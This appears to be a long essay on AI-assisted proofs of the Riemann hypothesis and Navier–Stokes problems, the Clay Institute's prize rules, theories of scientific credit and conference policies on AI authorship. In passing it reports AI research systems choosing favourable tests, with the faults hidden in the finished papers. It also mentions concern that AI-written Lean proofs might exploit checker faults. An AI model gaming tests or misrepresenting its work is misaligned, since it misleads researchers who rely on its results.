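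Pachter's criticism is fair when it comes to credit. Mathematicians rewarded people for being first to solve famous problems long before AI companies took an interest, and the companies chose those problems partly because everyone already agreed they mattered. The medallists are asking mathematicians to value explanation more than they traditionally have. That may be a good change, but mathematicians would have to make it as well as the companies.

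None of the AI companies seems to have published an official reply. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in a personal capacity in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the true value of mathematics is understanding, but predicted that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time, because mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding and even as proof. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb fully. He wrote that understanding an AI proof may take a community of mathematicians, as it does for some human proofs. The medallists had also said that willing mathematicians would be needed, but they doubted that enough would volunteer.

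## The Riemann hypothesis proof and the Clay Institute's prize rules

The Fields medallists had warned that AI systems could solve famous problems without giving mathematicians the understanding that used to come with a solution. Ten weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain from beginning to end. Computers confirmed within a day that it was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute then had to consider whether a correct proof was enough to win its prize and who could receive the money.

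### Primes and zeros

Prime numbers such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have no factors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many there are up to any number *x*. For one million it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis limits how far off this estimate can be. If the hypothesis holds, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards the error is less than

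√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

where ln is the natural logarithm. At one million this limit is about 550, and the actual error is 130.

Riemann expressed his hypothesis in terms of the zeta function:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The input *s* can have a real part and an imaginary part, which is a multiple of the square root of −1. The sum settles on a value only if the real part is greater than 1, but a standard method extends the function to every other input except 1. The inputs that make the function zero are called its zeros. Riemann proposed that all of them, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of exactly ½ and so lie on a single line. Each zero adds a small correction to the estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, and a zero off the line would allow larger errors.

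### Claude's August result

In the summer of 2026 Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the task. Two subagents developed the main ideas, and 13 fed ideas to those two. Another 30 looked for new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

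Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown over several decades that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2 per cent. It used a quadratic form, an expression like *x*² − *y*² whose terms can be positive or negative, in which zeros on the line contributed positive terms and zeros off it contributed negative ones. It then applied an inequality involving two averages that number theorists already knew how to calculate. Most of the ingredients came from recent papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, and from a 2000 paper by Bombieri.

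Goldston and another outside expert, Brian Conrey, examined the paper. Howlett reports in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have provided one. Maynard also praised Anthropic for giving due credit to earlier work. As with the unit distance proof, the novelty lay in combining known results in a way specialists had not tried.

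Maynard saw no way to get from this result to the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros are on the line would not be enough, because a percentage of an infinite set can miss rare exceptions. Perfect squares, for example, make up one in a thousand of the numbers up to a million, and their share shrinks towards zero as the range grows. In that sense, 100 per cent of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

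In October OpenAI published a result on a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to TechSpot, Tao called the result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge announced his proof the following month.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Unlike Sumner, Alpöge is a number theorist, and had planned since his student days to work on this problem. In the four-page note announcing the proof, he described a collaboration that ran from 6 October to 16 November. By his account, he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler test case, and found a similar setting for the full problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

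The argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting each repeated zero as many times as it repeats. If someone constructs a polynomial of degree 100 that has a zero repeated 10 times at every solution of some equation, the equation can have at most 100/10 = 10 solutions.

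This is hard to copy for whole numbers, because finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion to imitate the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts, or a thousand if *X* is a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

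He also credited OpenAI, writing that he had benefited from its mathematical results and had immediately recognised one of its arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. A rival company's model may therefore have contributed to the proof, as well as Claude.

Alpöge's note is unusually detailed about who contributed what, but it doesn't fully document where the work came from. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that he was only paraphrasing Claude's summary of the parts he understood least. He also works for the company that sells Claude, so his modesty is harder to assess than that of the Nobel laureates Merton relied on. His session logs would be better evidence of who did what.

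Some people were also suspicious because Alpöge announced the proof a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He called the timing "horrible" but denied a cynical motive. He said he had finished the proof late on the previous Sunday, had asked the company's leadership when he could announce it, and could not bear to wait any longer.

### A day of checking

Alpöge had a version of the proof in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it was unreadable. He released only the Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code came in 175,187 files and contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. It proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are similar functions that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ...

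Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does it exploit a fault in Lean?

Volunteers had answered all four by 21 November, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proved Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. The communities declared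 "full confidence" in the proof and congratulated Alpöge but did not mention Claude.

Another test helped to confirm that the formal statement meant what it should. Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

*e*^γ × *n* × ln ln *n*

where *e*^γ is about 1.781. This does not mention the zeta function, so a mistake in Lean's definition of that function could not affect its meaning. Combining the new proof with an earlier formalisation gave a proof of Robin's inequality, and that passed its checks too.

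The referees of the Kepler proof had spent years on a smaller argument and could not certify it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who independently compiled Alpöge's code, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

### Shortening and explaining the proof

Few mathematicians seem to have doubted the result after that. Thomas Bloom said the 250,000 pages surprised him more than the claim itself. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the proof would stand but that distilling its ideas would take years. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how "digested" they were and put this one last, behind the new proofs about the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations. He said one advantage was that mathematicians had a human author to ask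 for help.

People began working on a readable account almost immediately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help draft a guide to the argument for the original zeta function. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also tracks a much shorter Lean proof by Luke Sernau, his colleagues at Anthropic and Claude.

| Version | Date | Length | Complete proof? |
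|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 20 November | About 17 million lines | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, first draft | 21 November | 164 pages | No |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | No |
| Sernau's Lean code, readable edition | 25 November | About 300,000 lines | Yes |
| Sernau's Lean code, compact edition | 25 November | About 76,000 lines | Yes |

The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original and not much longer than Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem. Six proof checkers accepted it on 26 November. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, and the compact edition is good evidence that much of the original length was unnecessary. But shorter code does not explain why the argument works or which steps are important.

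Rubinstein's guide comes closer to an explanation but is still far from finished. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality that limits a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates he proves from known results. The inequality is the difficult part. Rubinstein reduces it to 13 further statements in classical language, but he proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for some details, so readers have to take the central part of the argument on trust.

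### Publication, waiting and acceptance

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) sets four conditions for a prize. A suitable journal must have published the solution, at least two years must have passed since publication, mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution, and it must answer the question in the official description.

A suitable journal must have named editors, expert referees who verify papers and a worldwide reputation, and it must be listed in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications. Code on Alpöge's website does not qualify, and the institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly. The institute can relax these journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. This might help with a Lean proof, but somebody would still have to publish it. Most journals would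 also refuse to list Claude as an author.

For the Riemann hypothesis, referees would have a verified argument but no paper. OpenAI did write a paper for its Navier–Stokes proof, but Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in October that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If they are right, Lean has confirmed the theorem but not the argument in the paper, and referees would still have to check that argument.

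The two-year wait starts at publication. Even if a journal had published a full account on the day of Alpöge's announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before 20 November 2028. The solution must also survive "rigorous examination" by mathematicians during that time. This rule makes sense for an ordinary paper, in which somebody may find a gap after a year (the gap in Wiles's proof was found sooner), but it does much less to catch errors in a proof that several independent programs have already checked line by line.

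To judge whether a solution is generally accepted, the institute may consider journal articles and books by independent researchers, conferences that discuss the solution, awards for it, and anything else that indicates a consensus. The Lean checks could count only in the last category. The other kinds of evidence show attention and approval, which a famous result can easily receive before anyone understands it.

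If a solution passes this stage and the institute thinks it merits detailed study, a committee of at least three people, including two experts, examines it and reports back. Matching the official problem should cause little difficulty in either case, because Mathlib's statement is the classical Riemann hypothesis and Fefferman's description of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force.

The Clay Institute has awarded only one Millennium Prize so far. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) recounts that Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, online from 2002 and won the prize in 2010. He never submitted the proof to a journal, and other mathematicians wrote out the details over several years. The institute has therefore already recognised a proof whose author left much of the explanation to others.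 But Perelman understood his own argument, and the delay of about eight years was partly because mathematicians needed to find out whether it was right. They already know that Alpöge's proof is right, but they may need longer to work out how it proves the Riemann hypothesis.

### Earlier insights, attribution and "any person"

Rule 8b directs the institute to pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights somebody else had already published. The institute may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. The rule could have helped with Perelman, who turned down the money and said Richard Hamilton, who had invented the method he used, deserved as much credit as he did.

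The rule also suits the Navier–Stokes problem, where it is easy to identify the earlier insight and who had it. Four days after OpenAI's announcement, theHigherGeometer imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since the institute could not give it to an AI system. The rule would clearly allow the institute to include them in an award, but giving them the whole prize would stretch its wording, which is meant for cases where somebody else produced the solution.

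It is much harder to apply to the Riemann hypothesis. If the argument uses most of the number theory of the last half-century, hundreds of people may have contributed to it. Someone would have to judge which insights were crucial and which were routine, and the Lean checks cannot show that. Rubinstein has begun a useful list of the published results that the code uses.

Rule 8d makes "any person" eligible, apart from those with close ties to the institute, such as its board members and anyone US tax law would disqualify. Claude is not a legal person, but a company can be, so the word "person" alone might not exclude Anthropic or OpenAI. However, another rule allows a divided prize to go to the solvers "or their heirs", which suggests that the institute had human beings in mind. None of the rules forbids the use of computers or requires the winner to have done a particular share of the work.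 Alpöge therefore appears to be eligible if the institute regards him as having solved the problem.

Under rule 8c, if the institute cannot decide who deserves credit for a solution, it may award nothing. It can reconsider if new information appears, but only after another two years. This may well happen with the Navier–Stokes problem, because OpenAI and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster have each announced a solution, and the question about training data remains open. OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize does not settle who deserves it. It is clearer who contributed to the Riemann hypothesis proof, but hard to decide how much credit each contributor deserves. The institute cannot pay Claude part of the money, so it would have to decide whether Alpöge contributed enough to receive the whole prize.

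Outsiders may not learn how the Clay Institute decides. It keeps its deliberations secret for at least 50 years, as the Nobel Foundation does, and does not explain its decisions to the people it considers.

### Should the prize wait for understanding?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not announced a decision on either problem. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from September, the institute said it hoped that analysing the work would lead to waves of new human understanding. Wang (王, 2026) reports in *OpenAI称破解数学“千禧年难题”* that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called it an exciting day but said that the evaluation would be careful and unhurried. On 4 December the institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", while insisting on human understanding. It added that it had created the prizes partly to encourage people to develop new structures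 and methods.

Bridson was more open about the difficulty. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," and "We haven't decided." He also told the YouTube channel Numberphile that the institute would not award the prize until mathematicians had extracted enough knowledge that people could understand. He thought the credit mattered more than the money, because beauty and fair recognition motivate mathematicians more than money does. This is close to Merton's account of what scientists get in return for publishing. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026), reports these remarks and notes that Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the prize.

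The published rules do not mention understanding, but they let the institute interpret them as it likes, and it takes "general acceptance" to require understanding. That reading was natural when mathematicians could hardly accept a proof unless some of them followed it, but formal verification now allows them to accept a proof that none of them follows.

One argument for waiting is that the prize problems were supposed to teach mathematicians something. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Tao compares them to lighthouses that attract people's efforts and worries that AI systems could weaken human understanding by solving them with little human input. Thurston would probably have agreed. If the institute paid as soon as Lean accepted a proof, it would reward the part of the work that AI systems now do quickly, but not the slow work of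 explaining the proof.

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage disagreed, asking in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash instead. Persiflage suggested that Alpöge had "discovered" the proof in a literal sense, like someone who finds a book in an enormous library and takes it off the shelf for others to read. After a commenter objected, Persiflage agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admitted to not knowing how to judge the achievement.

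Persiflage is right to defend releasing the proof. Keeping it private would have delayed the people who are now shortening and explaining it, and Alpöge was honest about how little of it he had mastered. Conrad's complaint would be stronger if Alpöge had claimed he could defend the argument in detail.

A checked proof is also useful before anyone can explain it. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". All of them are now theorems without the "if". Mathematicians can use them without knowing about theta lifts, just as people use the four-colour theorem without reading its list of cases. If acceptance means using a result and building on it, mathematicians can accept this one now.

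The institute also has not said how many people must understand the proof, or how thoroughly. Its rules let it share a prize with people whose earlier insights made a solution possible, but they have no similar provision for people who explain the solution afterwards. Rubinstein and others could therefore do most of the work the institute is waiting for without receiving any of the prize money.

The hypothesis is no longer in doubt, so the contribution to mathematics is complete in one important respect. The better reason for delaying the prize is that the institute also has to assign credit. It cannot sensibly apply rule 8b, or decide how much Alpöge contributed, until somebody can say which ideas made the proof work. The institute is therefore justified in waiting for a good account of the argument, but not in waiting for every number theorist to master it.

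Another proof could complicate the decision. About an hour after Tao wrote about Alpöge's result, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo also aiming to prove the generalised hypothesis. Vakil (2026) described it in *Hurried Announcement* as "all human, with no AI". Conrad had been reading it for months, and they had hoped to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Persiflage doubted the proof and thought Vakil should not have appeared to endorse it. But Persiflage gave little weight to the AI models' objections, because ChatGPT often treats easily fixed errors as serious.

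If Masullo or someone else can repair the draft, a journal might publish it before anyone has written a readable version of Alpöge's proof. The prize rules include nothing about priority, and the two-year wait starts at publication, not at the first announcement. The institute could then have to choose between the first correct proof and the first one people understood, or divide the prize between them.

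## Whether a machine can earn credit, and what credit is for

The Clay Mathematics Institute has to decide who deserves credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and it cannot pay Claude. People who disagree about such cases often want credit to serve different purposes. Some philosophers of science treat it as an incentive for researchers to do useful work. Journal editors treat it as a mark of responsibility for what a paper claims. Others see it as a deserved reward for an insight, or as an accurate record of who or what caused a result. An AI system has a much stronger claim to credit under some of these accounts than under others.

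### Credit as an incentive

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagined a group of chemists who all want to find the structure of one molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. But only model-building would have worked for this molecule, so they never find the structure.

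In a neighbouring country the chemists are selfish and want a prize. They can see that crystallography is crowded, so even if it succeeds, somebody else will probably win. If a method has a chance *p*(*n*) of success when *n* people work on it, and each of them is equally likely to get the prize if it succeeds, then each person's chance of winning is *p*(*n*)/*n*. Some chemists can improve their chances by switching to model-building, which is less promising but also less crowded.

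Say there are 30 chemists, crystallography has at most a 60 per cent chance of working, model-building has at most 30 per cent, and only one of the two can work. If neither method needs many people, Kitcher's formula gives a stable division with 30 × 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 20 chemists on crystallography and 10 on models. The selfish chemists, who divide this way, have nearly a 90 per cent chance of finding the structure, while the sensible ones, who all choose crystallography, have 60 per cent. Kitcher concluded that the desire for fame can help a community that would do worse if everyone followed the best evidence.

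Michael Strevens used the same approach to explain the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argued that the rule distributes researchers among projects in a way that benefits society, though it looks harsh because a researcher who comes a close second gets nothing for years of effort. Repeating a discovery adds little for society, so it makes sense for the second discoverer to get little reward.

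### Three researchers and two methods

A smaller example shows how much depends on the details of the reward. Three researchers can work on a problem by two independent methods. The first method succeeds with probability 0.5, 0.6 or 0.65 if one, two or three people work on it. The second succeeds with probability 0.3, 0.4 or 0.45. If the methods have chances *s*₁ and *s*₂, the chance that at least one succeeds is

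*s*₁ + *s*₂ − *s*₁*s*₂

The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both succeed.

| People on first method | People on second method | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.45 |

The best choice is to put two people on the first method and one on the second. A third person adds only 0.05 to the first method's chance, but can give the second method a chance of 0.3.

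Now suppose all three are working on the first method, and one of them, Lena, is thinking of moving to the second. She wants as much credit as possible. If both methods succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Reward rule | Lena's expected reward if she stays | If she moves | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on a successful method gets a full prize | 0.650 | 0.300 | Stay |
| Each successful method earns one prize, and its workers share it equally | 0.217 | 0.300 | Move |
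| Only the first method to succeed earns a prize, and its workers share it equally | 0.217 | 0.210 | Stay |
| Only the first method to succeed earns a prize, and each worker gets a share for what they added | 0.050 | 0.210 | Move |

The figure of 0.210 comes from two cases. The probability that only Lena's method succeeds is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that both methods succeed is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and she comes first half the time when they do, which adds 0.09.

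The priority rule therefore leads to the best division only if the winners share the credit sensibly. If they share it equally, Lena does slightly better by staying on a team that hardly needs her, but if shares depend on contribution, she moves. Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that Strevens assumed credit is shared by contribution. Scientific communities often don't share it that way, for example when a prize goes to the heads of a large team.

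Strevens also considered a rule he called Marge, which rewards researchers for what they add to their method's chance of success, even if another method succeeds first. Suppose one person is already working on each method and a third is choosing between them. The newcomer would add 0.10 to either method's chance of success, so Marge gives no reason to prefer one. Under the priority rule with shares based on contribution, joining the first method is worth 0.085 and joining the second 0.075. A success on the second method is more likely to duplicate one on the first, so it is worth less to the newcomer and to everyone else. The priority rule therefore leads to the 0.72 division here, while Marge might lead to the 0.70 one.

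Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that the scientists in such models know too much. They know how many people have chosen each project and how much one more person would help. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists who followed Marge and chose between an easy project and a harder one that needed more people. Each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain distance. At 24 units, everyone could see everyone else's choice. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easy project, although the community had enough people to make the harder one worthwhile. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. Real rivals may know even less, since OpenAI began working on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a false rumour.

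Rubin and Schneider object instead that no central body hands out credit for most discoveries. Scientists hear about results from one another and credit whoever they heard about first, which favours people with many contacts. One of their simulations had two groups that were equally good at research, but one had entered the field earlier. When members of both groups made the same discovery at the same time, the earlier group's members won the contest for credit in 42.3 per cent of cases and lost in 16.7 per cent. The rest were ties. When scientists also chose projects based on where people like themselves got credit, the community quickly moved away from the best division of work.

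The models are good evidence that selfish motives can help science, but much weaker evidence that the actual priority rule helps. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) adds that the defence of the rule relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate. Checking a mathematical proof in Lean removes most of that worry, but a laboratory that wrongly reports a new compound can still get credit for being first.

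### Contestants that do not want credit

Mo (2026) points out in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that AI agents have no careers, reputations or incentives. Praising Claude for the Riemann proof will not make it try harder next time or choose a neglected method. So the incentive account gives no reason to credit the agent. The agent's owner, however, does respond to rewards and decides what the agent works on.

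This can improve the division of work. A company that owned all three workers in the example would win whenever either method succeeded, so it would choose the 0.72 division even without the priority rule. Kitcher noticed a similar benefit among human scientists. Some methods are useless until enough people work on them, so nobody gains by switching first, but a laboratory director can solve this problem by moving a whole group at once. OpenAI used the same power over far more workers when it moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes.

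AI agents can make research less worthwhile for people who still depend on credit. Suppose that a company's agents work on the first method, and always finish first when both methods succeed. Lena's expected reward for working on the second method falls from 0.21 to 0.12. By one standard this is fair, because her work also raises the overall chance of a solution by 0.12, from 0.60 to 0.72. But that reward may no longer justify several years of her life. If she leaves, the company can replace her with more agents, but the field loses a person who would have come to understand the problem.

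A company also gets publicity and customers from solving a famous problem, whether or not mathematicians give it credit. OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on Navier–Stokes and then said it would not claim the prize. If credit is only an incentive, scientists have little reason to give such a company more credit and better reason to save it for people like Lena.

Engineers could build agents that do respond to something like credit. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe science as an economy in which researchers work in return for priority and reputation. They suggest that agents may need a reputation that others can verify cryptographically, to help them coordinate and share scarce resources such as laboratory time. An agent with a good record might then get to run more experiments. Credit would be useful here for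 managing machines, but it would serve more as a measure of reliability than as an honour.

### Credit as responsibility

Journals that refuse AI authors mostly argue that an author must answer for the work. Mo explains why accountability matters even when the author cannot say exactly where an idea came from. Colleagues can question a human scientist, who loses standing if the explanations are unreliable, and an institution can punish misconduct. An AI agent can answer questions, but its answers may not describe how it reached the result, and it faces no consequences if they are wrong. Mo concludes that AI may contribute while people remain accountable.

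That is a sound rule for deciding who signs a paper. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also reserves credit for people, which does not follow from the rule. If a dog digs up a hoard of Roman coins in a neighbour's garden, its owner is responsible for the damage but did not discover the coins. Bell Burnell argued that a supervisor who takes the blame for failure should share in the success. Her argument is a reason to give the responsible person some credit, but it cannot settle who had the idea.

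Formal verification also reduces the need for somebody to vouch for a proof. Mo's example is a knot theory project in which neural networks found patterns and mathematicians proved the theorems those patterns suggested. Nobody had to trust the networks, because the proofs did not depend on them. Lean does not check whether a result is new or whether the paper cites its sources, so a person still has to answer for both.

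### Whether a machine can be original

If credit is a reward for insight, an AI system must be capable of insight to deserve any. The argument that it isn't capable is that insight involves wanting to solve a problem, seeing why an idea might work and deciding that it is worth pursuing, as a mathematician does. An AI agent works on whatever its user asks, and may have no aim of its own and no understanding of what it produces. On this view, it can generate a new proof without being original, just as a kaleidoscope can generate a new pattern.

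*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that even a perfectly sound AI proof has value only insofar as it contributes to what mathematicians do together, by prompting the kind of work that they prompt in one another. An anonymous reviewer objected that a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would surely be worth more than a proof that a lone genius never shared. The paper answers that the AI proof would be valuable only because of the human activity it led to.

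This is too strict as an account of value. The Riemann proof turned hundreds of conditional results into theorems on the day it appeared, before mathematicians had engaged with its ideas. The unit distance proof meets even the strict standard, since mathematicians improved it and reused its techniques within weeks. Neither case establishes whether the system that found the proof deserved anything.

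The usual reply is that originality is a property of the result. Mo recalls the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and how others justify it. An accident led to the discovery of penicillin, and the chemist August Kekulé claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists could decide whether he was right without examining the dream. Likewise, mathematicians can decide whether a proof is new, and how far it goes beyond earlier work, without a theory of what happens inside a language model.

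Early discovery programs support this reply up to a point. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed BACON, which looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant, as in Kepler's third law. If distances are in astronomical units and periods in years, the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its period is about 1 for every planet. For Jupiter it is 5.2³/11.86², or 140.6/140.7. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says that BACON mattered because it broke part of scientific discovery into steps a machine could follow. If people get credit for ideas they reach by such steps, the steps alone cannot disqualify a machine. But Kepler also had to suspect that a rule existed and decide which quantities to compare, whereas BACON's programmers gave it the numbers.

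King's own project produced Adam, a system that did more. It chose yeast experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about gene function, ran them with laboratory robots and revised its estimates of which hypotheses were right. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. People had still chosen the subject and set out the background knowledge, as supervisors do for many doctoral students.

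The reply therefore works for results but does not show that a machine deserves a reward, since a meteorite can also be unique without having earned one. The objection about understanding is also becoming harder to defend. Claude suggested the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, which a supervisor would take as a sign of real insight in a student. The objection about aims is stronger. As far as anyone knows, Claude did not care whether the hypothesis was true and gains nothing if mathematicians credit it. Better evidence about what AI systems want, if they want anything, could change that.

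A name can tell readers where a result came from even when nobody has settled who deserves credit for it. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) observes that mathematicians attach names to truths that do not need them, as in Hilbert space or Noether's theorem. The names connect a result to a person, a school or a style of thought. This is harder with an AI proof, because it comes from a mix of mathematicians, models, formal libraries and institutions. Rubinstein titled his guide to the Riemann argument the "Alpöge/Claude proof", which told readers where the argument came from without deciding whether Claude had earned some of the credit.

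### A record of what caused the result

King proposes giving credit to an AI system when it generated the essential hypothesis or proof. This treats credit as a statement of fact, like a manufacturer's name on a telescope, so the system does not need to have aims or be able to take blame. Such credit can also help researchers learn which systems produce good ideas, and help a hiring committee avoid rewarding someone for an idea that came from a machine.

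King adds that such credit requires detailed provenance, meaning a record of where each part of the work came from. Mo says a useful record would log prompts, outputs and decisions automatically, because an agent can try thousands of options overnight, too many for anyone to write up afterwards. It would also link each conclusion to its evidence and note the model's version and settings. Such logs can also help reveal faults in the research. Mo cites a study of two AI research systems in which faults such as choosing favourable tests were easy to miss in the finished paper, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

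Keeping the logs takes storage and time, and it can expose private data. Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit them. A company may also have commercial reasons to keep them secret. Even a complete log covers only what happened after the agent started work, so it cannot show which papers in the training data led the model to an idea.

Somebody also has to decide which entry in the log was essential. OpenAI's agents exchanged far more messages about Navier–Stokes than a historian could read, and asking another model to summarise them would mean trusting that model's judgement about credit. One test is whether the result would have appeared without a particular contribution. The Riemann proof probably would not have appeared in November without Claude. The same is true of Alpöge, and of Stepanov, whose method Claude and Alpöge adapted, so the test identifies causes but gives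 no way to rank them.

For its own results, *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) lists the people who chose the problems and set up and ran the system, the company that trained the models, and those who digest the solutions, write the papers and explain them. These contributions are easier to record than the source of every idea. The list leaves out the model, although a separate entry for what the model did would be easy to add.

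Professional rewards may be the greatest threat to an accurate record of AI's role in discoveries. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that if AI help lowers the professional value of a result, researchers may avoid using AI on their best ideas, or use it without saying so. Early-career researchers have the most to lose. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that only 1.5 per cent of manuscripts disclose help from a language model, and that disclosing it lowers readers' opinion of a manuscript by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

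### New rules in theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer scientists had to make practical decisions about credit in 2026. In August, Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI were becoming more common and were comparable in quality to those at the field's major conferences. The committee of one such conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), has 99 researchers and voted for experimental rules for the 2027 meeting.

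STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that authors can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. They might then be unable to answer basic questions when they present the work. The committee also feared that it would receive too many papers to discuss properly. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and submissions to another theory conference had just risen by 66 per cent.

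STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all authors to be human and allows them to use AI if they disclose any use beyond light editing. Each author may now appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because the committee thinks authors should be willing to stand behind their work.

Every submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. An author can therefore have a correct, new and important theorem and still not get the recognition of a STOC paper, although the theorem remains public and anyone can use it.

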